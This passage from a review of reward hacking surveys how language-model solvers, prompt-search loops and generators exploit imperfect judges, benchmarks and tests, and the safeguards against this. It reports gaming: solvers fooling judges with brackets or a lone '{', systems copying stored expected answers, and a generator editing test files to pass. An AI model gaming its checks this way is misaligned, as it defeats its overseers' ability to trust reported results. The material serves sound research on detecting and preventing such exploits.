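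Another theory is that the pace depends on how much more capable the judge is than the solver. Wang measured this gap as logit(AUC) − logit(solver's accuracy), where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), and planned two comparisons to test the theory. In one, the 0.5B solver faced the 3B Qwen judge, a gap of 2.40, and the 1.5B solver faced the 7B Qwen judge, a gap of 1.49. On this theory, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to fool as the 7B judge, but its solver fooled it about 3.5 times sooner. The other comparison also went against the theory.

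These results favour judge quality over the gap as the explanation, but they don't settle the question. For a given solver, the gap is the logit of the judge's quality minus a constant, so only a comparison between solvers can distinguish the two explanations, and the experiment had only two solvers. Statistical tests over 12 combinations couldn't tell the explanations apart. Only one judge was smaller than its solver, and it solved the problems about as well as the solver did. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a solver that is much more capable than its judge.

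Wang also repeated the training while rewarding correct answers. The 1.5B solver's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), whereas no judge had produced an average gain of more than 4 points at any test, so this solver's earlier lack of progress was due to the judges. The 0.5B solver gained only 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error, so its lack of progress may have had other causes. Its collapse under the weaker judges does seem to be due to those judges, because it still got 32% right at step 150 when rewarded for correct answers.

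Accuracy on the training samples would have been misleading. It rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, in one case from 23% to 47%. But the solver chose words partly at random when generating these samples, and training mostly made it choose its most likely answer more often. When Wang tested four of the combinations without that randomness, accuracy had hardly changed.

To predict the depth of exploitation before training, Wang compared eight candidate predictors on eight combinations and chose one with a rank correlation of 0.95, against 0.76 for AUC. On three new judges, the chosen predictor put two of the three pairs in the right order, while AUC got all three right. Choosing the best of eight candidates on so little data is itself selection on a noisy score, so the chosen predictor was likely to do worse on new judges. Three judges are too few to show that AUC is better, since a random ordering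 would be right one time in six.

### KL penalties

Neither study used the most common safeguard, a penalty on the generator's KL divergence from its starting point. With such a penalty, the generator maximises

average score − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the strength. The best distribution under this rule multiplies the starting probability of each output by exp(score/β) and then rescales everything to sum to one.

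Suppose a generator initially uses a correct method 10% of the time and a misleading argument 0.1% of the time, and the judge gives both a score of 1. Both probabilities grow by the same factor, so misleading arguments remain about 1% of the accepted answers whatever the penalty weight β. If the judge instead gives the misleading argument 1.5 and β is 0.1, its probability grows by an extra factor of e⁵, or about 148, and it becomes more common than the correct method. A larger β would prevent this but would also limit the growth of the correct method, because the penalty depends only on how far the generator moves, not on whether its new answers are better or just overrated.

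The evidence from fixed reward models is discouraging. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, adding a KL penalty didn't change the gold score at a given KL divergence. The penalty made training level off earlier, much as stopping early would have done, though the researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 with their 14B non-reasoning judge and saw similar over-optimisation at all of them.

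Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained solvers on GSM8K with either a rule-based check of the answer or a small language-model judge given the correct answer. Without a safeguard, solvers trained with the judge learned to confuse it with extra brackets and formatting tags.

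| Safeguard | 0.5B solver, rule-based check | 0.5B solver, judge | 1.5B solver, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The 1.5B solver clearly improved with the KL penalty and collapsed almost completely without it. With the rule-based check, which is much harder to exploit, the penalty lowered the 0.5B solver's score by about eight points. This trade-off helps explain why, as Ackermann and colleagues note, some recent developers have dropped the penalty when training on rule-based rewards.

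Their alternative, the gradient penalty, subtracts a multiple of the squared slope of the average score with respect to the generator's parameters. The idea is that an exploit often sits on a narrow peak, where the judge gives a high score to one odd format and much lower scores to slight variations of it. The penalty steers training towards broader peaks without tying the generator to its starting point. In these runs, the slope also grew as the exploitation began, so it might serve as a warning.

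Ackermann and colleagues point out that a broad peak can be wrong too. A judge that overrates long answers of every kind would probably have a broad peak, so the slope would not reveal the error. Their proof also assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose from a fixed set of words, so the main support for the method comes from the experiments.

Two other papers describe drawbacks of a strong KL penalty. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks exploited its grader in up to 49.8% of cases. A stronger penalty reduced this but also kept the model's accuracy within three points of its starting value. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a case in which training was already making exploits rarer. A stronger penalty reversed that improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The paper explains that the penalty keeps the generator close to its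 original mix of accepted answers, which helps only if that mix is better than the one training would reach.

Kwa and colleagues proved that heavy-tailed scores can make a KL penalty completely ineffective. Their theorem doesn't apply if scores have an upper limit, so they suggest bounded rewards as one way to avoid the worst case. But bounded scores can still be inaccurate. For example, the judges that accepted invented policies gave marks from 0 to 9.

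### Early stopping

If the target first improves and then declines, the designer can stop at the peak. But the peak is hard to recognise when only the critic's score is available, because that score usually keeps rising.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule for environments with finitely many states and actions. A policy's total reward is linear in its visit counts, so a reward can be drawn as an arrow in the space of those counts, pointing in the direction that raises the total fastest. The rule assumes that the angle between the proxy's arrow and the true reward's arrow is at most θ.

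Suppose the next training step moves the policy at an angle φ to the proxy's arrow. The step raises the proxy at cos φ times the fastest possible rate. The true reward's arrow may lie up to θ further away, on the far side of the proxy's, so the angle between the step and the true reward is at most φ + θ. As long as this is below 90 degrees, the true reward must rise. That condition is the same as cos φ > sin θ, which gives the rule: stop when

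proxy gain per unit of policy change < sin θ × fastest possible rate.

Training should stop once the proxy rises at less than half its fastest rate if θ is 30 degrees, or less than 17% of that rate if θ is 10 degrees. The rate tends to fall during training because the policy runs into limits. When the probability of an action reaches zero, for example, the policy can't reduce it further and has to change in a less direct way.

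Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on grid worlds, randomly generated environments and decision trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, and never fell with it. But the rule stops training as soon as any true reward consistent with θ might decline, even though most of these rewards would have kept rising. Stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

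The rule also needs a reliable value for θ. If the real angle is larger than the estimate, the protection may disappear, and the critic's score would not reveal this. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, so the method still needs information from outside the critic. Their environments had at most a few hundred states, and estimating visit counts for a language model would be much harder.

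For language models, researchers have looked for warning signs inside the models. The survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues describes several, such as outputs whose internal representations in the reward model lie far from the usual ones. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stopped training when a detector of this kind signalled reward hacking. For a 7B Llama 2 model, stopping early gave better results than a KL penalty with the same standard reward model. GPT-4 both judged the results and identified which outputs counted as reward hacking, so the evaluation would have missed any exploit that fooled GPT-4.

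Stopping early can help only if training improves the target first. In Wang's experiments, training produced no clear improvement under any judge, and exploitation was well under way within 50 steps. The best stopping point for a solver facing the weakest judges was close to the start of training.

### Ensembles of critics

An ensemble scores each output with several critics. If their errors are unrelated, an output that one critic overrates by chance will usually get a lower score from the others. The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists two methods that are more cautious than averaging: taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty when the critics disagree.

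Averaging reduces only the errors that the critics don't share. As in the earlier example of a critic and a gold model with a common error, suppose each critic's score is the sum of true quality, a shared error and an error of the critic's own, each with variance 1. With k critics, the variance of the average score is 2 + 1/k. Selecting the best of 100 answers by average score gives the following results.

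| Critics | Winner's average score | Winner's quality | Overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.34 | 1.45 | 2.90 |
| 5 | 3.72 | 1.69 | 2.03 |
| Unlimited | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| A perfect critic | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |

Five critics provide most of the benefit of using several, but adding more never brings the results close to those of a perfect critic. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement doesn't solve this, because neither can detect an error the critics share.

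The two best-known experiments on reward-model ensembles are Coste, Anwar and colleagues' *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024) and Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues' *Helping or Herding?* (2023), whose subtitle states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), such work confirms that ensembles often reduce over-optimisation, especially when their members already differ before they are trained as reward models. It also shows that critics with related data, designs and preference labels can share the errors that optimisation finds.

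In their audit, Lyu and colleagues found that three judges often accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer. A 1.5B judge did so on 63% of problems, a 7B judge on 69% and a 35B judge released in 2026 on 85%. All three descend from the Qwen family of models, so an ensemble of them would offer little protection against this trick. xVerify, a 0.5B judge trained specifically to check answers, accepted each of the 14 test strings on at most 0.4% of problems. Adding it to the ensemble and requiring unanimous approval would have blocked these particular tricks.

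Wang measured how well exploits carry over between model families by showing a Llama judge answers marked wrong that had fooled Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge scored about zero or below on the depth-of-exploitation scale, so they fooled the Llama judge no more than ordinary wrong answers did. Answers that had fooled the stronger Qwen judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36, although some of those were correct answers that the automatic checker had misread.

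This suggests that a judge from another model family would catch many exploits, but the solver hadn't trained against the Llama judge. Adding a second judge to the training reward also rewards the solver for exploiting errors that both judges share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a generator against several evaluators at once and found that the reward became smoother, but accuracy on GSM8K still collapsed late in training while the ensemble's score kept rising. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends testing whether exploits that fool one judge on a panel also fool the others, since agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are right.

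Ensembles also take more compute to train and run. As *UMM-RM* notes, researchers have reduced this by having several critics share a network, with separate final layers. Sharing probably makes the critics' errors more alike, but an ensemble relies on its critics making different errors.

### Held-out checks

A second critic that is not used in training can check the one that is, as the gold judges did in the experiments with fixed critics. A drop in the scores it gives is a useful warning, but the second critic may share the training critic's weaknesses, as GPT-4.1 did when it preferred answers with invented requirements.

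True labels are more reliable, and relatively few are needed to detect a large failure. In the earlier example of a marker that accepted 84 of 100 answers, 43% of the accepted answers were correct in one case and 96% in the other. If someone checks 50 accepted answers, the margin of error (two standard errors) is about 14 points in the 43% case, easily small enough to tell the two cases apart.

Detecting small changes takes far more labels. Suppose a solver gets about 60% of problems right, and the designer wants to detect a five-point drop in a new version. If the two versions are tested on separate random samples, each needs about 770 checked answers before the drop is as large as two standard errors. Wang used 200 held-out problems, for which one standard error is about 3.5 points, and so doesn't rule out small gains under the judges. Testing both versions on the same problems usually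 reduces the number needed, because differences in problem difficulty cancel out.

The labels can be wrong. Wang's checker compared the final number in each answer with the key. In a sample of 300 answers that the judges had accepted and the checker had marked wrong, the checker was mistaken about 17, and 12 of those came from the 1.5B solver paired with the 7B Qwen judge. These errors matter more for good judges because they make fewer real mistakes, so the checker's errors make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

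Developers can also use held-out results to decide when to stop training. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a system for computing platforms that run many training jobs at once. The system halts a job when scores on separate evaluations indicate over-optimisation. In a simulated mix of healthy and failing jobs, 98% of the jobs it stopped were failing, and it stopped only 1.5% of the healthy ones. The researchers also tried two simpler rules, stopping every job at a fixed point and stopping a job when its training loss levelled off. One halted far too many healthy jobs, and the other stopped only about half as many failing jobs as EvalStop. The system has not been tested on real training runs, where the evaluations may share the critic's errors.

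## Is tuning a system to a benchmark the same problem?

A developer who uses a benchmark to choose between versions of a system makes the benchmark part of training. The benchmark, a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, then acts as a fixed critic. Building 100 variants and publishing the one that scores best is best-of-n sampling applied to systems instead of answers, so the published score is partly due to luck.

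How much this matters depends on why the benchmark overrates the winner. The system may happen to suit the particular questions, in which case its score will fall on a fresh set. Or the scoring rule may reward something other than the target, in which case the score will stay too high on fresh questions too. Studies of heavily used test sets have found little damage from the first problem, and the serious cases mostly come from the second.

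### Lucky questions

Suppose 100 variants all have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent mistakes. On a test of 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.4 points, so the best variant scores about 81% on average. On a test of 100 questions, the standard error is 4 points, and the best variant scores about 90% on average. Real variants share many of their mistakes, so their best score is inflated less.

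Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, point out that the same effect can distort scores throughout a leaderboard, because a model's rank depends partly on luck. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of tasks. Their correction estimates the bias by resampling the tasks. They prove that the remaining bias shrinks faster than 1/√N if the models fall into tiers with clear gaps between them.

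Developers can use each score to guide their next attempt, as well as to pick the best system. If a test of yes-or-no questions reports the exact score, a developer can change one answer, resubmit, and see from the new score which answer was right. Repeating this would reveal the whole answer key in about as many submissions as there are questions. But if a test of 10,000 questions reports only whole percentages, changing one answer usually doesn't change the reported score, so the developer learns almost nothing.

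A short argument shows how limited feedback protects a test set in general. Suppose a developer submits k systems in turn, each score can take r values, and only those scores guide the choice of the next system. There are then at most r^k possible sequences of scores, and so at most r^k systems that the developer could end up with. The developer's strategy fixes this list before anyone draws the test questions. For any one system on the list, the probability of scoring ε or more above its true accuracy on n questions is at most exp(−2nε²). Adding this up over the whole list shows that, with 95% probability, the final score is too high by at most

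√((k log r + 3) / 2n).

With 10,000 questions and scores in whole percentages, this limit is about 5 points after 10 submissions and 15 points after 100. If the developer prepares 100 systems in advance and picks the best, the list has only 100 entries and the limit is about 2 points. A leaderboard can also report a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. A thousand submissions that produce only five new scores then have a limit of about 5 points, the same as ten ordinary submissions.

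These are worst cases, and few developers try to extract the answer key. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) measured what happens in practice, using 120 contests on the website Kaggle. Contestants submit predictions for a whole test set without knowing which examples are in its public part and which are in its private part. They see only their public score until the contest ends, when the private score decides the winner. If contestants had overfitted to the public part, their private scores would be lower than their public scores.

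In most contests the two scores were nearly the same. In one of the four accuracy contests with the most submissions, the public scores of the top tenth of submissions were only about one point too high. The contests with large gaps generally had very small test sets or had not divided the examples at random. The public part of one small test set had just 90 examples. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 10,000 test examples.

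The number of queries alone doesn't explain why Kaggle contestants overfitted so little. The largest Kaggle contest scored on accuracy received 35,247 submissions, and a language model that writes 256 answers at each of 150 training steps queries its critic about as many times. But each Kaggle score was an average over 249,344 examples, whereas in training the critic scores each answer separately. The contests also compared predictions with known labels instead of using a judge that could be persuaded.

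In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Researchers had been tuning their systems to these two image benchmarks for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet images and by 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 images, which looks like severe overfitting.

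But the ranking of the models hardly changed. Later models also lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas they should have lost more if years of tuning had caused the drop. AlexNet, from 2012, fell by 12.5 points on the new ImageNet images, while the best model in the study fell by 10.7. Each extra point on the original test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images, and they could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest new candidates. The rankings on both benchmarks were therefore fairly trustworthy, but the accuracy figures depended heavily on how people had selected the images.

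### Image scores that rise without better images

No answer key exists for a generated picture, so researchers on image generators scored them with another neural network. The Inception Score uses a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet:

score = exp(average of KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))).

Here p(y|x) is the network's probability for each category given the image x, and p(y) is the average of these probabilities over all generated images. The score is high when the network gives one category most of the probability for each image and the images cover many categories. Its maximum is 1,000.

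Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, took images from a GAN and used the Inception network's gradients to find small pixel changes that would make the network classify each image in a chosen category with near-certainty. They cycled through all the categories. The images looked no more natural than before, but they scored 900. Real ImageNet photographs score about 64, and the best published generators of the time scored around 10.

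This attack needed access to the critic's internals, which a developer who reads only the final score doesn't use. Barratt and Sharma argue that choosing models by their Inception Score has a similar effect, though they expect it to be significant only if a research community does this for a long time. They didn't measure this slower effect.

The Fréchet distance, or FID, largely replaced the Inception Score. It uses the same network to turn each image into 2,048 numbers, called features, and then compares the features of real and generated images:

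FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½),

where μ_r and μ_g are the average features of the real and generated images, Σ_r and Σ_g are their covariances, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Because FID looks at real images, a generator can't do well simply by making the network confident. But the features still come from a network trained on ImageNet, which has no category for people. When Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, mapped which parts of generated portraits affected FID most, they found mainly areas outside the face, containing things like seat belts and bow ties.

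They then lowered FID without changing the generator or any image. For each data set, they generated 250,000 images, calculated how often to pick each one to minimise FID, and drew 50,000 images at those rates. As a check, they computed the distance using CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

| Images | FID, before → after | CLIP-based distance, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 → 1.78 | 2.76 → 2.64 |
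| Cats | 8.25 → 3.05 | 8.94 → 7.98 |
| Cars | 5.65 → 2.11 | 7.75 → 7.33 |
| Places | 12.96 → 3.59 | 16.35 → 14.54 |
| Dogs | 10.25 → 5.92 | 4.25 → 4.04 |

FID fell by 42–72%, which would normally count as a breakthrough, but the CLIP-based distance fell by only 4–11%. The favoured images didn't look clearly better than the rejected ones.

Something similar had already happened by accident. The generator Projected FastGAN learned from a discriminator built on an ImageNet-trained network, and matched the FID of the older StyleGAN2 on faces. But its faces were visibly more distorted, human raters preferred StyleGAN2's, and StyleGAN2 also scored better on the CLIP-based distance. The discriminator had probably led the generator to reproduce the kind of ImageNet detail that FID measures. The critic used in training and the critic used for evaluation shared a bias, much as the small judges and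 the gold judge did in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for spotting failed training runs and for comparing settings of one system. They find it unreliable mainly for comparing systems with different designs or training methods.

### A leaderboard based on votes

Chatbot Arena rates chatbots using votes from users who compare two anonymous models at a time. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time. Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some companies had tested many private versions there and published only one version's score. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models.

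Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names to show that luck alone could help. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The site's operator, LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. Both sides are right, because a company that is allowed to hide its lower score benefits even when the difference is only noise.

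Singh and colleagues give two estimates of the benefit from simulations, about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. The operators object that such figures depend entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. According to the operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the inflation from luck is proportional to √(log M / n) for M variants with n votes each. They put it at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

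A rough calculation supports the operators on this point. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents and no ties, the standard error of a model's rating is about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical models would be overrated by about 14 points. That inflation shrinks as new votes come in after release. The larger simulated gains come mostly from choosing among variants that really differ, and the operators see nothing wrong with a benchmark that helps companies find their best model.

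But "best" here means most popular with the site's voters, and new votes don't correct for their tastes. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised for human preference. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. They also added the publicly released version to the site. Willison complained that their first reply to Singh and colleagues didn't address the main issue, that hiding low scores encourages companies to game the ranking.

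Companies also receive data from the site, which is far more informative than a score. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with answers judged by a language model, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The Arena's operators point out that this wasn't a test on the Arena itself. Liu and colleagues' generator also won on this family of benchmarks with invented user requirements, so a gain on Arena-Hard is weak evidence of better answers.

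Under the policy LMArena (2025) published in September, a model tested before release keeps a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive. Companies may still test several variants and receive the results privately. By April 2026 the site, now called Arena, also required written confirmation that the tested model was the one the company would release (Arena, 2026). These rules address lucky scores and swapped models, but they don't stop a company from tuning a model to the voters' tastes and then releasing it.

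Language-model judges are biased too. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) analysed GPT-4's verdicts on a set of chatbot answers and found that it favoured longer answers, answers shown second, and models from its own provider. Collecting more verdicts would make these biases easier to measure, but wouldn't reduce them.

### Automated search for better prompts

Developers can also leave the tuning to a language model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of doing this for contract review and code assessment. One model rewrites the prompt of a working system without changing the weights of the system's model. The system then runs again, and the loop keeps the new prompt if the pass rate doesn't fall. For many of the tasks, an LLM judge decides what passes.

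In one case, the system had to find faulty contract clauses and explain each finding, and a judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. The search changed the prompt to make every explanation begin with a stock passage full of the judge's favoured terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at finding faulty clauses didn't change.

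Testing the prompt on new contracts would not have exposed this, because the judge would have favoured the same words there. The same weakness affects Wahi's best evidence of real improvement. Of 100 cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 used for tuning and 10.5 points on the 19 held back. The similar gains suggest that the new prompt wasn't merely fitted to the tuning cases, but a language-model judge marked both groups.

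Wahi also tuned a judge's own prompt to make its ratings of software match those of senior engineers. The judge matched 80% of the ratings in a tuning set of 15 code directories, but only 51.9% in the full set of 54. With 15 items, one standard error is more than 10 points, so luck in choosing the prompt could account for part of the difference. The labels also differed, because engineers had rated only 15 of the 54 directories and a model calibrated to their ratings had labelled the other 39. The 51.9% is therefore mostly agreement with another model.

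Some of the exploits depended on the surrounding software rather than on the judge or the questions. In one early run, the search replaced a judge's entire marking scheme with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained any ratings, so the software silently filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. This was closer to the engineers' average than the judge's real ratings had been, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop kept the broken prompt.

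In other runs, systems with access to the file system found stored results from earlier tests and copied the expected answers. They passed all 47 cases in one set, compared with 68.1% without that access. The copying was discovered because one case mistakenly required the system to flag a full stop as a fatal violation, which no system would do if it read the contract honestly. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases, so that a perfect score is a warning of cheating. These reports come from one developer's private systems, mostly with small test sets and single runs, so they show that such failures occur but not how often.

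### Does it matter what the optimiser changes?

Wahi's other paper of September 2026, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares three ways of optimising against the same critic: training a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting its prompt. It proves that if one method can produce every output distribution that another can, the critic's worst possible overrating is at least as large under the first method. This is only a limited version of the idea that rewriting prompts is safest because a prompt can't change a model as freely as training can. The result doesn't predict which errors a real search will find.

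The paper illustrates the point with a system that has five possible answers. Training can change their probabilities freely, while a prompt can only shift them along one fixed direction and by a limited amount. It then applies two faulty critics. One overrates two poor answers that the system rarely gives at first, and the other overrates a worthless answer that the system already gives half the time. The table shows the average true quality, from 0 to 1, under the strongest optimisation considered.

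| What the critic overrates | Before | Training | Best of 4,096 | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare poor answers | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| A common worthless answer | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The prompt's limited reach protects against the rare errors, because it can't concentrate probability on them, but it gives almost no protection when the overrated answer is already common. Training and selection also do better against the first critic if they stop earlier, peaking at about 0.67 and 0.68 respectively. These numbers come from an invented example, and real prompts shift probabilities in more complicated ways.

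One practical advantage of prompts is that people can read them. A reviewer could have noticed the stock passage in the contract system's prompt, whereas the same habit would be very hard to find in a model's weights. But reading a prompt is not enough to predict its effects. One of Wahi's rewrites passed the automatic checks and a review by another language model, but cut the pass rate on its test set from 88.9% to 33.3%.

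## Does it help to retrain the critic as the generator changes?

A generator can train against a fixed critic, much as developers tune systems to a fixed benchmark, but designers can instead keep retraining the critic on the generator's latest outputs. The main reason to retrain is distribution shift, where the outputs the critic judges come to differ from those it learned from. For example, a critic trained on a solver's early solutions has some basis for scoring similar ones, but it has to extrapolate once the solver's style or typical mistakes change.

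Exploitation also makes a flaw easier to find. In the earlier example, the critic accepts a misleading argument that at first appears in only one output in 1,000. Someone who checks 200 early outputs has an 18% chance of seeing it. Once half of all outputs use it, a new sample of 200 will contain about 100 examples, and a critic retrained on them can learn to reject it. But this works only if the labels are right. If whoever labels the new outputs also falls for the argument, retraining makes the critic more confident in its mistake.

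Christiano and colleagues found early evidence of the problem in 2017. They normally collected comparisons throughout training, but in one variant they collected them all at the start. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised it behaved oddly. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

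A critic can also fail when it stops distinguishing good answers from slightly better ones. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) points out that as a language model improves, its answers to a prompt become similar in quality. If the model gives answer i with probability αᵢ and the critic scores it Eᵢ, the average score is Σ αᵢEᵢ. Moving a little probability from answer j to answer i changes this average at the rate Eᵢ − Eⱼ. A critic that scores only broad qualities such as clarity may give both answers the same score, which makes this rate zero, so training does not favour the better answer.

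DynamicRubric therefore writes a new marking scheme for each prompt after reading the current model's answers. The model that writes the scheme is rewarded for criteria that some answers meet and others don't. If a share v of the answers meets a criterion, the reward is v(1 − v), which is 0.25 when half of them meet it and 0 when all of them do. Swapping every "yes" and "no" leaves this reward unchanged, so it doesn't indicate which answers are better. A criterion such as "uses bullet points" could earn the maximum. To correct for this, the scheme-writing model is also rewarded when its criteria put already ranked answers in the same order as the existing ranking.

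In experiments over several rounds, evaluators updated on the current model's answers gave stronger supervision than older versions did. With 8-billion-parameter models, the method also produced better open-ended writing than training against a 70-billion-parameter reward model did. Tencent now uses a model trained this way to answer WeChat search queries. In user trials, it increased the number of searches and the time people spent, but these measures are also proxies. The trials compared it with the previous production model, not with one trained against an older evaluator.

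### Human examples

A collection of human work can supply the outside information, as real images do for a GAN's discriminator.

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to accompany a live melody with chords, without knowing which notes would come next. When reinforcement learning rewarded only chords that fitted the melody, models learned to repeat a few safe chords. A musician who played with one such model said it "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

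The researchers added a second reward, −log(1 − D), where D is a discriminator's estimate that a chord sequence came from real songs. The discriminator reads only the chords, so a dull sequence loses reward for being unrealistic even if it fits the melody. Realistic chords that ignore the melody still lose reward for fitting badly.

| Model | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of real songs only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
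| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

Harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity is roughly the number of distinct patterns among the accompaniments. The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony, and the gain held up over three training runs.

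Twelve experienced musicians also gave this model the highest average ratings and rated it significantly above an older reinforcement-learning system for speed of adaptation and their sense of control. The older system had learned from fewer songs and without a bonus for varied output, so the ratings don't isolate the discriminator's effect.

The discriminator did not prevent every failure. When Wu and colleagues removed hand-written penalties for faults such as silence and repetition, the model produced malformed chord sequences. Doubling the weight on the discriminator's reward lowered harmony to 0.456, presumably because the model followed the melody less closely.

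Training both sides brings back the instability of GANs, including the risk that the discriminator gets too far ahead of the generator. To deal with this, Wu and colleagues updated the discriminator once for every five generator updates during a 200-step warm-up. After that, they updated it only when the generator's average realism reward over the last three updates exceeded 1, which corresponds to a discriminator output (D) of about 0.63. They updated the discriminator only 67 times over 1,000 generator updates.

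Human examples can also supplement automatic tests. In *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), the generator's reward is

reward = (1 if the answer passes the tests, 0 otherwise) × D.

An answer that fails the tests gets no reward, however human it looks. The discriminator trains only on the generator's passing answers, so it can't succeed just by detecting that the generator makes more mistakes than people do.

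In one experiment by Damani and colleagues, the generator had to write a program that combined a few numbers to reach a target, and return the program with an unchanged test file. It could cheat by editing the test file instead of solving the problem. The researchers measured cheating by running each program against the original tests. When the test result was the only reward, over 96% of answers passed by cheating at each of three KL penalty settings. With the discriminator, only 1% did, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, almost as high as when the original tests supplied the reward.

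Cheating increased briefly around step 30 and then fell. Damani and colleagues think that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as the generator's work. The formula for an ideal discriminator illustrates how this could happen. About 10% of the examples in this experiment also cheated. If half of the generator's passing answers cheat, an ideal discriminator that treats cheating as a single category gives a cheating answer a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 and an honest one a score of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64.

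By the same formula, if only 5% of the generator's passing answers cheat, a cheating answer scores 0.67 and an honest one 0.49. An ideal discriminator would therefore favor cheating answers until they were about as common as in the examples. The actual rate ended well below 10%, so the formula isn't the whole explanation. Still, a discriminator learns what is typical of the examples, whether or not it is right. The examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini model, so the experiment doesn't directly test human examples.

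The same paper did use human work for two other tasks. In bug fixing, a generator trained only on test results tended to rewrite whole programs. With a discriminator trained on people's fixes, it made small edits, and its accuracy rose from 50% to 65%. In story writing, the discriminator at first relied heavily on length, which made story length swing up and down during training. Giving the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone made training more stable.

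Damani and colleagues trained the discriminator alone for the first 20 steps, and later updated it only when its accuracy on the latest outputs fell below 80%. They also used a replay buffer of earlier outputs. Half of each training batch came from the generator's most recent passing answers, and the other half was a random sample of all its passing answers so far. Like the hall of fame in competitive co-evolution, the older answers guard against forgetting. The researchers say that these measures reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

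### True labels

A discriminator learns what human work looks like, which may not be enough to tell whether a solution is correct. If the correct answers are known, the critic can learn directly from the generator's mistakes. Anil and colleagues proposed prover–verifier games for this purpose in 2021. The prover is a generator that tries to convince a critic, called the verifier, and the rules of the game determine whether the prover learns to give trustworthy answers. Their experiments were small. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of the idea to language models solving school maths problems.

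Each round of their training has three steps:

1. A small verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. It trains on equal numbers of both, written by the starting prover and by provers from earlier rounds.
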